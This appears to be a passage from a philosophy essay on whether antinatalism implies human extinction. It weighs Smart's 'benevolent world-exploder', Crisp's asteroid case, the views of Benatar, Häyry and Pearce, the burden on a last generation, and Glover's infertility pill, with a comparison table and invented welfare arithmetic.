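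The complaint is a good objection to arguments about totals but a weaker one to the argument from risk. Prospective parents care intensely about what will happen to their child, and Smyth grants that ordinary people can make sense of a warning that her life would be full of suffering. A mother's satisfaction on her deathbed does little to answer a son who has spent his life in pain. Smyth also admits that philosophers who think moral reasons apply to us whether or not they can move us may reject his starting point.

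A couple still can't get their answer from a national average. Vance infers from his figures that every birth has at least a 25 per cent chance of leading to some horror, but an average of 25 per cent could combine a risk of 10 per cent for some couples with 50 per cent for others. He accepts that people with Huntington's disease, or living through the war in Gaza, have stronger reasons than most not to have children, so couples with safer prospects must have weaker ones. He could reply that parents are bad judges of their own risk, since hardly anyone expects to raise a violent man or a daughter who will marry one. That is a good reason for couples to start with the average and depart from it only on solid evidence, such as a genetic test.

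## Does the argument lead to human extinction?

A philosopher who advises most couples against having children has to ask what would happen if everyone took the advice, though a couple deciding about one child does not. Humanity would end when the people now alive had died. Many people think this refutes antinatalism. The objection is strongest against views that give suffering great weight, because they seem to make extinction desirable as well as likely. If humanity survives, billions more people will live, and some of their lives will be terrible. If the happiness of the others can't make up for that, it seems better that no one else is born.

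### The ruler and the asteroid

Knutsson traces the objection to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory, on which no good can counterbalance certain evils. The best-known version is in Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism*, his 1958 reply to Popper. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying a natural death, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If only suffering counts, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked, and called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". He admitted that the ruler might be breaking Popper's two other principles, against intolerance and tyranny, but he thought anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would let that goal override them.

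Smart's example is a problem mainly for people who give happiness no weight. Someone who gives suffering a finite weight can often reply that the victims would have had enough happiness to outweigh their suffering. That reply doesn't answer Crisp's argument in *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021). He asks whether someone who could deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth ought to do so. Extinction would be bad for most of us, but good for people dying in agony that drugs no longer control, so we have to weigh their interests against ours.

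Crisp borrows a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine living through every painful and pleasant experience that will ever occur if life continues. Crisp would choose not to live through them. He then imagines an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure, and thinks it reasonable to hold that no amount of good could make up for the torture. If so, letting an asteroid hit and end life on Earth would lead to the best outcome. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that the question deserves far more attention.

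Lewis's test is a poor guide because in it one person undergoes everybody's agony, while in the real future most people would not be tortured. The hour of torture is harder to dismiss. Crisp suspects that we underrate such pain because victims can't convey it and even they forget it. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found during a remission that she could no longer recall the pain at all.

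### Three separate claims

Smart's argument conflates three claims: that an empty future would be better, that people should stop having children, and that someone is permitted to end existing lives. Each needs its own defence. As the Lisbon earthquake showed, judging one outcome better does not settle what anyone is permitted to do.

| View | Would an empty future be better? | Should people stop having children? | May anyone kill to bring it about? |
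|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Yes, if suffering would not return | Yes, unless births spare others more suffering | Yes, if that minimises suffering |
| Lexical threshold | Yes, if such terrible lives are sure to occur | Not settled | Not settled |
| Benatar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Häyry | Yes, if everyone chooses it | Yes, unless further reasons reverse the duty | No |
| Conditional antinatalism | Only if births would stay bad on balance | Many couples should, for now | Not settled |
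| Utilitarianism with equal weights | Only if suffering would exceed happiness | Only if births lower the total | Yes, if that raises the total |

Knutsson's reply to Smart rests on the last row. Suppose someone could kill everyone and replace us with beings whose total welfare would be slightly higher. A utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally has to approve. Knutsson finds this worse than killing to prevent horrors, since we sometimes accept killing to stop something terrible but hardly ever to make room for more happiness. He is right that utilitarians who reject negative utilitarianism because of the ruler have a similar problem. But the comparison doesn't help someone who rejects both theories because both would permit mass killing.

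Negative utilitarians also have practical reasons against violence. Attempts to kill everyone would probably fail and cause great suffering, and people who want less suffering need the cooperation of others. Knutsson doesn't think these reasons remove the objection in principle, because on either theory killing everyone could still be right in some situation.

Most antinatalists avoid the problem by denying that only total welfare matters. In his 2006 book, Benatar argues that it would be better if humanity died out "as a result of there being no new people". He distinguishes this from killing humanity off, which he rejects because existing people have an interest in continuing to live.

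Häyry reaches the same verdict by giving the need to run one's own life as much weight as the need to avoid suffering. He thinks humanity would be acting rationally if everyone freely agreed to have no more children, but would have no duty to do so, because agents have no moral duty to pursue their own interests. If humanity chooses to continue, it accepts the resulting suffering, and nobody may overrule that choice. He has also written that in a thought experiment he might press a button that made everyone vanish, since nobody would be left to complain, but that he would not encourage anyone to invent such a button.

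This protects the living from killing and coercion. It explains less well why humanity may choose to continue, because Häyry treats humankind as one agent that accepts its own suffering, but many of those who will suffer are not yet born and can't accept anything. He makes the same point against couples who claim a right to have children.

### Disowning the result

Häyry and Sukenick sort antinatalists by how they deal with extinction. Some accept it, whether for humans alone, for every creature that can suffer, or for all life. Some regard it as an unwanted side effect of a justified refusal to have children. Others avoid it by allowing some births or hoping that technology will let existing people live indefinitely.

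People who call extinction a side effect can appeal to the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, an act with a bad effect may be permissible if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent doesn't intend the bad effect or use it as a means, and the good achieved is proportionate to the bad. The condition about intention is hard for some antinatalists to meet. An antinatalist who objects only that childbirth harms women could avoid extinction by supporting artificial wombs. One who objects that future lives will be bad has no similar way to avoid it, Häyry and Sukenick argue, because she wants there to be no future lives.

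Their argument works against Benatar but not against every conditional antinatalist. Someone who opposes births because one child in ten will have a bad life would be glad if medicine prevented the bad lives and humanity went on. For him, extinction is a regrettable side effect of preventing those lives. Cabrera can reply differently, because he thinks having children uses them as mere means. If that is wrong whatever the consequences, people who refrain are not to blame for the end of the species, though it may be unfortunate.

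### The last generation

Even if humanity ended voluntarily, the last generation would grow old with nobody to nurse them, produce their food or keep the power on. Benatar admits that the final people would suffer a great deal unless the end came quickly. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that he treats them as a single group, ignoring that some people can get the essentials of life far more easily than others. The objection is fair, since the poor would probably lose their hospitals first.

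The size of this burden affects how humanity should end, if it should. Suppose each generation has 1,000 people and each new life is worth −12, like that of the average child in the hundred births at a weight of 4 on suffering. If births stop at once, each of the last 1,000 people suffers 10 extra units. If each generation is instead half the size of the one before, just under 1,000 more people will ever live. Suppose that having half as many successors costs each of these people, and each of the original 1,000, only 2 extra units:

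stopping at once: 1,000 × 10 × 4 = 40,000 units of harm

halving each time: (1,000 × 12) + (2,000 × 2 × 4) = 28,000 units of harm

On these invented figures, an antinatalist who adds up welfare should prefer a gradual decline. She must then approve of creating almost a thousand people whose lives she thinks are not worth starting, so that others can have an easier old age.

However, the burden does not justify keeping the population at full size. If the population stayed at 1,000 for three more generations and people then stopped having children, the new lives would add 36,000 units of suffering and the last generation would still suffer its 40,000, because each generation that has children to look after it leaves them with the same problem.

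The calculation changes if life improves. Suppose that after those three generations medicine raises the value of the average birth from −12 to 10. Four more generations would then make up for the 36,000 units lost. A conditional antinatalist who expects this has a reason to want fewer births rather than none, because only a surviving population can grow again. But people in the bad period would suffer for the sake of a better future they will not see. A strict negative utilitarian can't reason this way, since on that view even the best possible life is worth only zero.

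### A planet without people

David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, argues in his review of Benatar's book that antinatalism is the wrong remedy, partly because any inherited tendency to remain childless dies out with the people who have it. He concludes that voluntary childlessness can never end the species. If he is right, antinatalism won't cause extinction in practice, but antinatalists still have to say whether they would welcome it.

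His other reason is that humans are the only species able to systematically prevent harm to other animals. If we disappeared, wild animals would go on starving and eating one another. Pearce wants humanity to survive long enough to redesign ecosystems and rewrite genomes until no creature suffers, after which coming into existence would be good. Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's comments on Mogensen, adds that even if all sentient life ended, it might evolve again and suffer for hundreds of millions of years. So someone who believes in a lexical threshold and expects humanity to abolish suffering soon should think extinction very bad.

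Häyry and Sukenick dismiss Pearce's plan as a relic of 1990s technological optimism, still unfulfilled three decades later. The delay is a good reason to doubt his confidence, but his argument requires only a reasonable chance of success. The more serious doubt is whether surviving humans would use their power as he hopes. People now reduce the number of wild animals, perhaps greatly, but they also run factory farms. In 2018, the philosopher Todd May thought the torment we inflict on animals was severe enough to take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable.

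### How deep a threshold can go

Mogensen avoids the conclusion by setting the lexical threshold so deep that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad. Crisp can't do this, because his threshold is a single hour of torture, which many people have already endured. A threshold for whole lives can more easily be set that deep. But people mostly come to believe in a threshold through horror at what real victims have suffered. If it lies deeper than any life anyone has lived, then enough happiness can make up for those victims' suffering, and the belief loses much of its support.

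A threshold also doesn't determine how bad killing is, as Vinding argued about the destruction of Omelas. Someone could consistently hold that no number of happy people makes up for one tortured life and that murdering everyone would be worse still.

### Reasons to keep humanity going

If a catastrophe killed everyone, billions of people would die, but billions will die even if humanity survives. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the main difference is that other people will outlive them if humanity survives, and asks why this matters so much. One answer is that more good lives will follow, but conditional antinatalists doubt this. Two other answers don't depend on how well those lives go.

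Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we do depends on the assumption that others will live after us. He considered a world in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet people would probably lose interest in cancer research and perhaps even in writing novels. This is a reason to want successors. It also suggests that the last generation would lose interest in many of its activities, as well as lacking younger people to nurse and feed it.

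Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable in itself, in something like the way a species or a language is, and that we therefore have reason to preserve it. On his view, humanity's value is not the sum of its members' happiness, so someone can hold the neutral view about each child and still want the human race to continue.

These reasons suit the conditional antinatalist, because a few million people could carry on the species as surely as ten billion. They give a couple little reason to have a child while other people are having plenty. But they still have to be strong enough to justify the terrible lives that even a small population would contain over thousands of years. They also fit badly with Pearce's plan, because if the aim is to conserve humanity as it is, descendants with rewritten genomes and no capacity for misery might not count as its survival.

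### If everyone chose it

Other philosophers see no need to avoid the conclusion. Vinding suggests that people confuse extinction with killing. If everybody freely stopped having children, humanity would end without anyone being killed, and an earlier end would probably mean fewer deaths, because everyone who is born dies. He also suspects that evolution has left us with what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an existence bias, which makes continuing to exist seem good almost whatever the consequences. That is plausible, but evolution also gave us our horror of pain, so the same kind of argument could equally discredit giving suffering great weight.

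Hanage suggests that a death may not harm someone if it completes the best way she could have lived the rest of her life, and asks whether something similar could be true of a species. Häyry would wait for everyone to agree, and until then would only try to persuade people, but more than eight billion people will never all agree.

Jonathan Glover imagines a pill that would make everyone who takes it infertile but give them better lives, without the hardships the last generation would otherwise face. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) supposes that if nobody takes the pill, existing people have a welfare of 8 and many future people have 10. If everyone takes it, existing people have 10 and there are no future people. McMahan, who thinks extinction is the worst outcome that could practically happen, believes that taking the pill makes things worse. Since it is better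 for everyone alive, he concludes that it must be worse because the good lives of future people are lost.

Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, but she thinks a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. As with Eve's and Zeke's complaints, only the miserable ever exist to bear a loss, so taking the pill makes nothing worse. Roberts also warns that if extinction is the worst outcome, it may be worth avoiding even when survival makes life much worse for many people.

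Now suppose that one of the future people will live in torment from birth to death. McMahan would presumably still refuse the pill, accepting this person's torment and a worse life for everyone now alive for the sake of people who would never have missed existing. Anyone whose lexical threshold puts the tormented life beyond what any number of good lives can make up for has to think it better to take the pill, even if trillions of others would have had lives happier than any so far. Benatar has to think it better even if the worst thing in any future life is a pinprick. On Roberts's view, the tormented life is now a reason to take the pill, and the others' happiness can't be a reason to refuse it, unless good lives can neutralise the misery in the greedy way that Broome found absurd. A conditional antinatalist who gives suffering a finite weight will refuse the pill if there are enough good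 lives, and must then agree with the pronatalist that they make up for the tormented one.
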